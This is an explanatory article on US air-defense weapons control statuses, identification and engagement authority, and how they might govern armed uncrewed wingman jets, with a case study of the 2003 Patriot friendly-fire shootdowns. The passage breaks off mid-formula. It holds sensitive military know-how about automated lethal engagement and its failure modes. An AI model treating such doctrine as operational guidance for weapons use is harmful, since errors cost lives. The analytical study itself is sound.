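# Weapons free, tight and hold: air-defense weapons control status and its use for uncrewed combat aircraft

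## Background: how air defenders decide to shoot, and what an uncrewed wingman is

A weapons control status is a standing order that sets the conditions under which air-defense weapons may fire on aircraft and missiles in a given area for a given time. US forces use three, from most permissive to most restrictive: weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold. The order applies to fighters, missile batteries, warships and even soldiers with small arms. Until now, it has gone to a trained person in a cockpit, at a console or behind a gun. The US Air Force is now buying armed, uncrewed jets to fly beside crewed fighters and take on many of the same missions.

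Most of the procedure described below comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the manual that governs US air defense when the services fight together. Some of the wording may have changed in a newer edition, dated 6 April 2023 according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

### One engagement, step by step

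Suppose an enemy jet heads for a port defended by two fighters on patrol and a battery of Patriot, the US Army's long-range ground-based missile system.

The process begins with detection, when a radar on the ground, on a ship or on an airborne warning aircraft receives an echo. People chose where to put the sensors days earlier, based on terrain, weather and the likely direction of attack. When the echo arrives, software does nearly all the work of separating an aircraft from hills, birds and noise. It does not always succeed, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that traditional air-defense systems have difficulty detecting and tracking small drones that fly low and slowly.

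Before a crew can shoot at an echo, a computer or an operator has to evaluate the detections and turn them into a track, the digital record of one detected object. The track includes the object's position and an identity label. Units exchange tracks and orders over Link 16, the encrypted data network that connects US and allied aircraft, ships and ground units. The battery may therefore know about the jet before its own radar detects it. But systems implement the network's messages differently and their displays vary, so two crews may see different identity information for the same track. For that reason, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise planners to consider using fewer identity labels, to reduce confusion and the risk of friendly fire.

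The next step is identification, and weapons free and weapons tight differ in how far it must get before a crew may fire. The best-known tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft shows that it is friendly by answering a coded radio signal. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because it may be a neutral aircraft without the military codes or a friendly one with a broken transponder. The second case is common enough that the Joint Chiefs of Staff want plans to include procedures for bringing home aircraft that cannot identify themselves.

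Crews have other ways to make a positive identification. A pilot can identify the other aircraft by sight, a controller can match a radar contact to a position report given over a secure voice channel, and some sensors can recognize an aircraft from its physical characteristics without its cooperation. If these methods fail, crews rely on procedure. They presume that an aircraft is friendly as long as it keeps to the prescribed routes, altitudes and times, and they may presume that it is hostile if it breaks the rules and nothing else indicates that it is friendly. They may also apply one aircraft's label to the others flying in formation with it, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "guilt by association".

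Software can do the labeling too. Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard radar and missile system, can both assign identities with no person in the loop. This saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, firing on civilians, and accidental protection for an enemy the software mislabels. The area air defense commander, who runs air defense for a joint force, develops the criteria for assigning identities, and the joint force commander approves them. The criteria form a logic tree that sorts each track into a category such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.

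Identifying the jet as hostile does not by itself give anyone permission to fire. Rules of engagement, the orders from higher command on when and how force may be used, might forbid a shot across an international border, or a shot by a fighter at something its pilot cannot see. Firing also requires engagement authority, the power to decide that a particular air or missile threat will be fired on. This authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area air defense commander, who may delegate it further. A separate and lesser power, commit authority, lets an officer send the fighters toward the jet or have the battery track and target it. Firing still requires a further decision, even when the same unit holds both powers.

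The level of command that holds engagement authority depends on the target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the lowest-level short-range units may decide whether to engage cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may decide whether to engage ballistic missiles. For enemy aircraft, the decision normally stays with the commander of an air-defense sector or someone higher. A ballistic missile leaves very little time and has nobody aboard, whereas a wrong decision about an aircraft can kill a friendly crew or a planeload of passengers. So in our case, the battery would normally have to ask a higher headquarters about this track. Against other threats, the headquarters more often monitors its units and intervenes only when it has to, for example to stop two batteries from shooting at the same target.

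Before the battery fires, fire-control software works out whether the jet is within reach and when to launch, and an operator ordinarily gives the command. Some surface-based systems also have an automatic mode, in which the system carries an engagement through to firing unless an operator stops it. People's role in that mode is limited to setting up the system beforehand and intervening if they choose to.

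In the last step, guidance, the missile flies toward the point where it should meet the target. Many types receive corrections from a radar on the ground or from the launching aircraft until the missile's own seeker takes over near the end. No person steers the missile. A commander can still give an emergency order to stop firing, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff extend to missiles already in the air "if technically possible".

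If the fighters had taken the shot, the steps would have been the same, but the work would have been divided a little differently. A fighter pilot on air-defense duty normally works under a controller, on the ground or in another aircraft, who points out targets, gives headings and passes on an identification when there is one. Pilots may run an intercept on their own when they are authorized to or are too far out for a controller to direct them. A lone pilot may then have to read the track, judge the identity, remember the rules and fire, and an uncrewed wingman would have no pilot aboard to do these things.

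### Why the order has to stand in advance

Defenders facing a single jet might have time to ask headquarters about everything, but that stops working when targets are numerous or detected late. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 15 kilometers a minute, so a radar that detects it 150 kilometers away gives the defenders ten minutes. A cruise missile at the same speed, flying so low that the curve of the earth hides it until it is 35 kilometers away, gives them a little over two. If twenty tracks appear at once and headquarters spends thirty seconds on each in turn, the defenders wait ten minutes for an answer on the last one. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real staff can work on several tracks at a time, but adding staff will not fix a procedure in which every shot needs its own conversation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also conclude that "no one commander can control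 the detailed actions" of so many units, so commanders plan centrally, prepare responses ahead of time and leave the execution to people lower down.

Air defenders can't simply shoot at whatever comes, because the sky also holds their own side's aircraft and often civilian ones. Friendly strike aircraft return from the direction of the enemy, which is also the direction of an attack, and enemy aircraft may follow them in. Fighters sometimes patrol the return route to check for such followers. Planners also divide the airspace into zones where missile batteries normally do the shooting and zones where fighters do. They combine the two only when they have great confidence in the shared picture of the airspace, because otherwise the batteries could shoot down their own side's fighters.

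Defenders can therefore make two kinds of error: they may let a bomber through while waiting for certainty, or kill a friend by firing without it. No procedure removes both errors, and in a fast fight reducing one usually increases the other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat this trade-off as a commander's decision. Their example is a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, some perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, in which it may be right to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire so that fewer attackers get past the defenses.

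A weapons control status is a way to make that choice once, in advance, for everyone in an area. Authority over it originates with the area air defense commander, and it operates within the rules of engagement. A two-word order can change what hundreds of crews may do, but this works only because the crews already know the current rules of engagement and what counts as a hostile identification that day, and can tell when they are under attack. They need to recognize an attack because no status takes away the right of self-defense.

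### The uncrewed wingman

An uncrewed wingman is a jet that onboard software flies while a person elsewhere, usually the pilot of a nearby fighter, assigns it tasks such as a patrol. The US program is called collaborative combat aircraft. The aircraft can carry air-to-air missiles; Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* mentions trial flights of one design with the AIM-120, a standard US missile for shots beyond visual range.

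F-22 pilots are to be the first to direct these aircraft from the air, probably with a touchscreen tablet in the cockpit, and the Air Force is also developing a portable ground control system. Nobody has settled how many wingmen one person will control. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) cites past suggestions ranging from three to eight for each crewed fighter. It also reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned on 1 December 2026 that the mental load on operators in general is already "literally overwhelming", and that the choices left to a pilot with wingmen will have to be simple.

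A pilot who must approve every shot by several wingmen while flying a fighter in combat faces the same queue of tracks as the headquarters staff in the example above, with less help. A standing order to the wingmen would shorten the queue, but it would also move part of the decision away from the pilot. Cropsey, for one, still described a human in the middle responsible for the lethal decisions, including what to shoot.

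The software that would have to carry out such an order is a separate product from the aircraft. The Air Force calls it mission autonomy and has six companies under contract for it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing to become the primary supplier, which the service plans to choose by summer 2027, but it can still license software from any of the six over the six years of the contract. A common technical standard owned by the government makes it possible to switch software, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes work to show that programs from different companies will run on different airframes under that standard. Human crews learn what weapons tight means from shared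 doctrine and training, but for uncrewed aircraft several companies might each write their own version of that status in code, and all the versions would have to behave alike.

As of December 2026, the Air Force has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. The first Fury built at Anduril's Ohio plant came off the line on 27 July (Stassis 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). When the Air Force announced the contracts, it planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032 (DefenseScoop 2026, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*). Trevithick described that as an increase over recent plans (2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft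 By 2032 Now*). The first aircraft should enter service around 2030.

By then, somebody will have to decide what these aircraft may shoot at and when they need permission first. For crewed fighters, the area air defense commander decides much of this by setting a weapons control status, and trusts the pilot to know what it means. Can a commander give the same order to software?

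## What weapons free, tight and hold permit

Under each weapons control status, permission to fire depends on the identity label on the track, whether the target is attacking the unit, and any direct order about that target. A crew that knows the status and these three facts should be able to tell whether it may fire without calling anybody.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the three states this way:

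- Weapons free is the least restrictive status. Units may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight is the normal status. Units may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold is the most restrictive status. A unit may not fire unless it is defending itself or has an order to fire from the proper higher authority.

The definitions of weapons free and weapons tight both include the words "in accordance with current ROE" (rules of engagement), so neither status can authorize a shot that those rules forbid.

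This wording dates from 2017. The public can't check it against the April 2023 edition, because online access to current joint manuals requires a military identity card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*. The scheme has probably changed little. The U.S. Army (2020) used the same three definitions in its main air-defense manual and again in *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022). Both manuals predate the new joint edition. But the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without the authority of doctrine, still lists the status as one of an area air defense commander's three tools for managing the battle, along with air defense warnings and fire control orders. A manual shared by four services gives more detailed procedures. ALSSA (2023), the center that publishes it, keeps some appendices on a classified network and lists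 a worldwide review in October 2025, so details may change again.

The table below shows whether a unit may fire. The rows for friendly, unknown and hostile tracks apply only when the target is not attacking the unit and nobody has given an order about it.

| Track | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | No | No | No |
| Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| Hostile | Yes | Yes | No |
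| Attacking the unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subject of a direct order to engage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each looser status keeps all the permissions of the stricter ones. Moving from hold to tight adds hostile tracks to the permitted targets, and moving from tight to free adds unknown tracks.

A "yes" in the table means only that the unit may fire. In the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.8*, which covers how ordinary ground units deal with aircraft, a commander who sees a hostile aircraft that is not attacking must still decide whether to fire, and may choose not to because a shot would give away the unit's position. Software that applied the table correctly would still need a way to make that decision, or a person to make it.

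The table has no row for neutral tracks, a label an airliner might carry. Read literally, the definition of weapons free would permit a shot at a neutral aircraft, since it is not a friendly one. The condition about the rules of engagement protects the airliner. The U.S. Army made this limit more explicit in 2022 by adding a reference to the law of armed conflict to the definition. A human crew hardly needs the reminder, but software that encodes the definition without the rules around it may shoot at airliners.

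### One unidentified jet under each status

Suppose a jet does not answer an IFF challenge and flies past a missile battery without turning toward it. The battery's crew has no orders about the jet and knows nothing else about it.

The battery may fire under weapons free, because nobody has positively identified the jet as friendly, but it may not fire under weapons hold. Under weapons tight, it may fire only if the jet's silence is enough to classify it as hostile, and Army manuals allow either answer.

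In the U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a 1996 manual for teams armed with the shoulder-fired Stinger missile, a string of short beeps means that the target's IFF reply was wrong or missing and the target is unknown. By that standard, a crew under weapons tight may not fire on the jet. But the U.S. Army wrote in 2020 that an aircraft may count as hostile for "not providing an appropriate friendly identification code". If that criterion is in force, the same jet is hostile and weapons tight permits the crew to fire.

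The two texts do not strictly conflict, since one explains what a tone means and the other covers what a commander may choose to infer from silence. But a commander who adopts the harsher criterion makes weapons tight almost as permissive as weapons free without changing the status. What a status permits on a given day therefore also depends on that day's identification criteria.

The battery's crew may also lack the authority to label the jet hostile. The U.S. Army normally leaves the power to assign identities with the highest headquarters that can manage the engagement, but usually delegates it further down for short-range units. A Stinger team might decide for itself that the jet is hostile, while a Patriot crew would more likely wait for a higher headquarters to decide.

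Suppose the jet turns and attacks. If it attacks the battery, the crew may fire under all three states, whatever the jet's label. If it attacks the port next to the battery, whether the crew may fire depends on the status. Under weapons free, the crew could have fired already. Under weapons tight, the crew may fire once someone with the authority changes the label to hostile, and the U.S. Army counts the start of an attack on an asset as one of the grounds for doing so.

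Weapons hold is harder to apply when the target is the port rather than the battery. The U.S. Air Force cautions that self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others", and commanders normally specify whether it does in the special instructions that accompany their orders. If those instructions do not extend self-defense to the port, the crew has to ask for an order to engage, even while the port is being bombed.

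### Who bears the cost of not knowing

Weapons free and weapons tight both permit fire on hostile tracks and forbid it on friendly ones. They differ only on unknown tracks, which crews may fire on under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A commander who chooses weapons free therefore puts the people in unidentified aircraft at risk, including any friendly pilots with broken transponders, while choosing weapons tight shifts the risk to people on the ground, because some of those aircraft may be bombers.

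Some rough arithmetic shows when each choice makes sense. Let p be the probability that an unknown track is hostile, F the harm from shooting down an aircraft that is not hostile, and H the harm from letting a hostile one through. Suppose, for simplicity, that every shot hits. The expected harm from firing is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected harm from not firing is p × H. Firing does less harm when

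p > F / (F + H).

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a hostile aircraft that gets through would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken shot, the threshold drops to 1%. This is why a mass attack that may include nuclear warheads can justify weaker identification. Over a region with many airliners and few enemy aircraft, p is tiny, so weapons tight is the better choice by the same calculation.

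Nobody can measure these quantities during a raid. A status also applies to every unknown track in its area, including those that look harmless, so the commander has to base it on a guess about the typical unknown track and can't adjust it for each one. Better identification makes the choice of status matter less, because it leaves fewer unknown tracks. If crews could label every track as friendly or hostile, weapons free and weapons tight would permit the same shots.

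### Self-defense

Every weapons control status leaves the right of self-defense in place. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that right covers threats of attack as well as attacks in progress. The U.S. Army also makes self-defense a duty, requiring commanders at every level to do whatever is necessary to protect their units and equipment when aircraft or missiles attack.

Under weapons free and weapons tight, the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally allow any unit directly threatened by a missile to engage it, "friend or foe". That makes sense, as a stray friendly missile is as dangerous as an enemy one and has nobody aboard. The provision does not mention friendly aircraft, so a crew mistakenly attacked by a friendly fighter would have to rely on the general right of self-defense and decide quickly whether the fighter's pilot was likely to realize the mistake.

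Weapons hold is therefore not an absolute ban on firing. A crew under hold may fire if it believes it is about to be attacked, but two crews can read the same maneuver differently. One might see a jet descending toward a runway, and the other a jet starting a bombing run. An uncrewed wingman would need either a person watching at the time or a test written into its software beforehand to distinguish an attack from a close pass. Its designers would also have to know what the aircraft may defend. The special instructions might cover only the aircraft itself, or they might include the crewed fighter beside it, which is presumably most worth defending.

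### Which weapons, threats and areas a status covers

Several statuses can be in force at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow different statuses for different weapons and different parts of the airspace, and a separate one for ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army adds that a status can apply to a type of aircraft.

A commander might order weapons free against ballistic missiles, weapons tight against jets, and weapons hold against helicopters because most of the helicopters in the area are friendly. A Patriot battery there would be under three statuses at once, and its crew would have to know what kind of object a track was to know which status applied. The difference between free and tight matters less for ballistic missiles. They have a distinctive flight path and the U.S. Army generally considers them hostile, so few should remain unknown for long.

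Weapons control status can also differ by area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff mention weapons free zones around key government infrastructure while the surrounding airspace is under tight or hold. An unidentified aircraft can become a permitted target just by straying into such a zone.

A fighter moves between areas during a fight, while a missile battery usually stays in one. The fighter's weapons control status can therefore change when it crosses a boundary, without anyone issuing a new order. Some boundaries also move. For example, warships generally keep a missile engagement zone around an aircraft carrier, and the zone travels with the carrier. An uncrewed wingman would need to know its own position, the current boundaries, and which status applies to its weapons and to the kind of target in front of it.

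Long-range missiles create another difficulty, because a fighter and its target can be in different areas. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe weapons free and weapons tight as conditions on "weapons systems within a defined volume of airspace", which suggests that the shooter's position determines which status applies. Yet the danger to other aircraft is mostly where the missile is going. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat boundaries between sectors and units as areas of risk and want procedures for shooting across them to be planned and rehearsed. When an engagement crosses a unit boundary, the threatened unit normally has priority of fire.

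The definition of a weapons control status covers fighters and does not mention a pilot, so it seems to include uncrewed fighters as written. An uncrewed fighter may not, however, be able to apply the status.

### Older manuals and allied rules

It is unclear who first used the three terms. The joint manual that defines them, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, dates back to at least 1999. That edition was revised in February 2007, and further editions followed in 2012, 2017 and 2023.

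Older Army manuals help explain why the definitions of free and tight call for different evidence. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 44-18-1*, a Stinger manual from 1984, the missile's IFF equipment helps the gunner and team chief identify friendly aircraft. Under weapons free, a crew only has to look for proof that the target is friendly, which IFF can provide. Under weapons tight, the crew needs evidence that the target is hostile, which must come from another source unless the commander has decided that a failure to answer IFF is enough. Weapons free is therefore easier to carry out with simple equipment, but more dangerous for any aircraft whose transponder fails.

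Allies share at least some of the procedure. The engagement-process appendix of the US Army's *FM 44-46* implements a NATO standardization agreement, STANAG 3880. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also tell US commanders in a multinational force to follow multinational doctrine the United States has ratified. A US crew may therefore have to apply definitions agreed with allies, and an uncrewed aircraft flying with allies may have to do the same.

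### Warnings, fire control orders and modes of control

An air defense warning is an estimate of how likely an attack is, and it gives nobody permission to fire. White means an attack by aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise that a change of warning should not automatically require a specific action. When the color changes, commanders should reconsider several things, including weapons control status, weapon readiness and unit positions. A unit can be under warning red and weapons tight at the same time, and probably often would be, because tight is the normal status.

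U.S. Army units also use local warnings. "Dynamite" means that aircraft or missiles are attacking or inbound now, generally within 15 kilometers of a division's or brigade's area. "Lookout" means that aircraft or missiles are within about 30 kilometers but not yet threatening, or that there is still time to react. "Snowman" means no threat at present. A fast jet covers 15 kilometers in about a minute, so a unit that hears "dynamite" may have no time to ask for a looser status.

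A fire control order applies to a particular engagement, while a weapons control status stays in force until somebody changes it or it expires. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list three main orders. "Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to fire on a designated target. "Cease engagement" or "cease fire" stops the firing sequence against a target, but the unit may keep tracking it and missiles already in flight may continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, which requires the unit to stop firing and, if technically possible, keep missiles in flight from reaching the target. That is probably impossible with some weapons, such as the Stinger, which homes on heat and needs no control from the gunner after launch.

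Weapons hold, hold fire and engage hold are easy to confuse. Weapons hold is a standing status that still allows self-defense. Hold fire is an emergency stop. Engage hold applies only to Patriot and to THAAD, the Army's high-altitude system against ballistic missiles. It prevents the system from automatically engaging one specified target but does not stop missiles already in flight. The U.S. Army uses it mainly to avoid starting a second engagement of a target before the first has finished. A person who confused these orders over a bad radio link could stop the wrong thing, and software that received them would have to distinguish all three.

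The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.8* describes two more orders. "Cover" tells a unit to prepare to engage a target if directed, for instance because another unit is already firing at it. "Stop fire" temporarily halts an engagement because something inside the firing unit is unsafe. Anyone in the unit who notices the danger may give this order, but an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to notice it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define fire control orders as instructions to surface-to-air units. A weapons control status also applies to fighters, but they take their directions from a controller rather than through fire control orders. An uncrewed wingman that can receive a status would therefore still need an agreed way to receive the equivalents of "engage" and "hold fire".

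The mode of control determines whether a unit has to ask before each shot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe three modes for certain surface-based systems. Under centralized control, which is normal for aircraft, the unit must get permission from a higher headquarters before engaging each track. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the unit and steps in only when necessary. A unit operates autonomously once it has lost all contact with its headquarters and must act on the rules and status it already has.

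A "yes" in the table therefore does not always mean that a crew may fire without asking. Suppose that a Patriot crew is under weapons tight and centralized control, and a hostile jet appears. The status permits the shot, but the crew must still ask permission. For the crew, this is much like weapons hold, since in both cases it fires only on an order or in self-defense. But if communications fail, a crew under weapons tight may engage hostile targets on its own judgment, while a crew under weapons hold may only defend itself.

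For an uncrewed wingman, the combination of mode and status would matter more than the status alone. These modes were not written for fighters, but the same choice arises. Under weapons tight, the aircraft has little freedom if the pilot must approve every shot, but if the pilot only watches and intervenes, the aircraft can fire at any track labeled hostile unless the pilot stops it in time.

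## Patriot: a status carried out by automatic fire control

Patriot crews have worked for decades under this arrangement, in which software can fire while a person only watches. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a US fighter fired on a battery that was treating it as an enemy. The investigations that followed show how a standing permission to fire can go wrong when it depends on labels that software assigns.

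### From echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van called the engagement control station, which holds the fire-control computer and its operators. In the van, a tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile (Bertuccelli, 2004, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*). Several batteries answer to a battalion headquarters, where a tactical director oversees the fight.

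*FM 44-100-2*, a U.S. Army handbook from 2000, describes a sequence in which the radar searches its sector and passes data on each track to the computer. Each track needs a classification as well as an identity label. The classification gives the kind of object, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home on radars, so one approaching a battery is probably attacking it.

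A missing IFF reply affects both labels. Patriot software recognizes hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official British summary of one of the shootings. A broken transponder therefore makes an aircraft look more like both an enemy and a missile.

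The control station then ranks the threats. For a ballistic missile, an important factor is where it will land, which the computer predicts and displays to the crew as an ellipse. In 2003, Patriot batteries did not engage six Iraqi missiles because of their predicted impact areas, according to a US Central Command spokesperson cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

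Whether an operator orders the launch or the system fires automatically, the computer sends a launch command to one of the launchers and then guides the missile. The newer PAC-3 missile destroys its target by hitting it directly.

Bertuccelli gives rough times for these steps: 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load the data, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes, so a crew working at this pace had time for a check or two but not for a long discussion.

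### What the operator can stop

Besides its automatic mode, Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the system does not fire until an operator authorizes the engagement (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In both modes, an operator can abort a missile in flight. The difference matters most when the crew does nothing because it is confused, distracted or out of the van. An automatic battery will then fire, while a semi-automatic one will not.

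Patriot has separate mode settings for identification and engagement. An older U.S. Army manual, *FM 44-15-1*, lists an automatic and a manual identification mode alongside the two engagement modes. When both functions are set to automatic, no operator action is needed between radar detection and launch.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else at that altitude could be mistaken for an incoming warhead, and in a nuclear war Safeguard's users would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator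 can influence an engagement short of stopping it.

### Where the status comes in

The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *FM 44-85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* lists the weapons control status among the procedures the joint air commander uses to control Patriot units. Unit leaders are to understand how their system implements these procedures and use that understanding to give permission to engage. Bertuccelli shows a panel in the control station that displays the status to the crew near the attack warnings, and lists "weapon control areas" among the items drawn on the operators' screens.

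Neither Bertuccelli's slides nor the manual's chapters on operations explain how a crew enters the status in the computer, or whether the computer would block a shot that the status forbids. The U.S. Army covers tactical software in a companion volume and some technical details in a classified one. If the panel only displays the status for the crew, a battery in automatic mode would comply with it only to the extent that the crew had chosen matching settings.

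Permission to fire can differ by type of target. Crews are to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because very little time is left for a decision once the system has classified a target as one. A battery assigned only to missile defense engages aircraft only as higher authority directs, and only if this does not distract it from the missiles. This is not the manual's wording, but such a crew is close to weapons hold for aircraft while its computer fires at ballistic missiles automatically.

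That was roughly the situation in Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job there was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, for which crews had separate rules of engagement. A crew's options for dealing with a track therefore depended heavily on whether the computer had classified it as an aircraft or a missile.

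### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second jet began its descent, its flight path matched a Patriot battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them and got no reply to an IFF interrogation. They fired, killing the jet's pilot and navigator.

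The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found many contributing factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to fit what Iraq was known to have. The board also found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, although early press reports suggested that it had strayed from its return zone.

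The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the battery reached its battalion through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board describes the battery as operating autonomously. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, notes that this left the crew with only one source of identification, Mode 4, which then failed.

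The Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode or the weapons control status. It says the crew launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode better, but Bertuccelli notes that the 2003 shootdowns are believed to have happened in automatic mode. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement, and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

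The Patriot crew could have prevented the shootdown by waiting. The board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Whether waiting was realistic depends on how long the crew had, and the sources disagree. The board gives about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. In a minute the crew might have called the neighboring battery, which had a data link to the battalion, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than read the screen. Waiting would also have seemed reckless to a crew that believed a missile was about to hit them. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying with a failed IFF, but they did not know that theirs had failed.

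### The F-16

On 25 March, a Patriot radar illuminated a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board reported that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system.

The battery's crew had left it in automatic mode while they took cover, and its radar mistook the F-16 for an enemy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. The article does not specify whether the computer had classified the jet as an aircraft or a missile, or what the weapons control status was. If its account is right, nobody was at the console to intervene, and the battery met the formal requirement for human supervision only in that its crew was nearby.

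### The F/A-18

Because of the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch and had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and only standby was preventing a launch. According to Hawley, the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

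Accounts differ on what the system was tracking. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and when the PAC-3 missile switched on its seeker to look for a target, it found the F/A-18 instead. According to Central Command's summary, as described in a news report in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's coordination center then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. If Hawley is right, even a perfect IFF reply from the jet might not have helped, because the battery fired on a track that was not the jet.

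The tactical director could have intervened by leaving the launchers on standby, the battery crews could have switched to semi-automatic mode, and someone could have aborted the missile in flight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to end the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

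The standby order worked as a safeguard only if everyone remembered whether the system was in semi-automatic mode, where "ready" was a harmless preparatory step, or in automatic mode, where it was an order to fire. An uncrewed wingman's status would raise a similar problem if its practical meaning depended on a separate setting for how much the aircraft may do alone.

### Why a stricter status would not have helped

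If every Patriot battery in Iraq had been under weapons hold for aircraft, the crew that shot down the Tornado could still have fired, because weapons hold allows self-defense and they believed that a missile was attacking them. The F/A-18 would have been no safer, because the battery that shot it down was firing under its permission to engage ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down both aircraft even though it had no role against aircraft in Iraq, which is about as restrictive as a commander can be.

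A status therefore offers little protection against a wrong label. Tightening it prevents some wrongful shots, such as those at unknown aircraft, but not those caused by mistaking a friend for an attacker. Under weapons hold, without a direct order to engage, the rules permit only this kind of wrongful shot. Neither better crew discipline nor software that applies the status flawlessly would prevent it.

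One remedy is to withdraw the exception for self-defense. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific authorization for each shot. This is stricter than weapons hold. It would prevent a shot like the one at the Tornado if the Air Force's controllers recognized the aircraft, but Hawley judges that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure to be practical. In his view, the order took Patriot out of combat. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the order's effect on defense against them was never tested.

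### One in 20,000, or one in five

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls behind the friendly fire. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as exercises had already shown many times. Patriot, airborne warning aircraft and Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks nearly as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was also largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. The board thought such a protocol would suit heavy missile attacks, but the war involved only nine engagements of ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

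US Patriot units made only eleven engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were wrong. The system looks much safer when the errors are counted per sortie, because two wrongful shots in 41,000 sorties is one per 20,500.

Both figures are correct. Let N be the number of friendly sorties, f the chance that a sortie ends in a wrongful shot, and M the number of enemy missiles correctly engaged. The wrongful share of all engagements is then

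f × N / (f × N + M).

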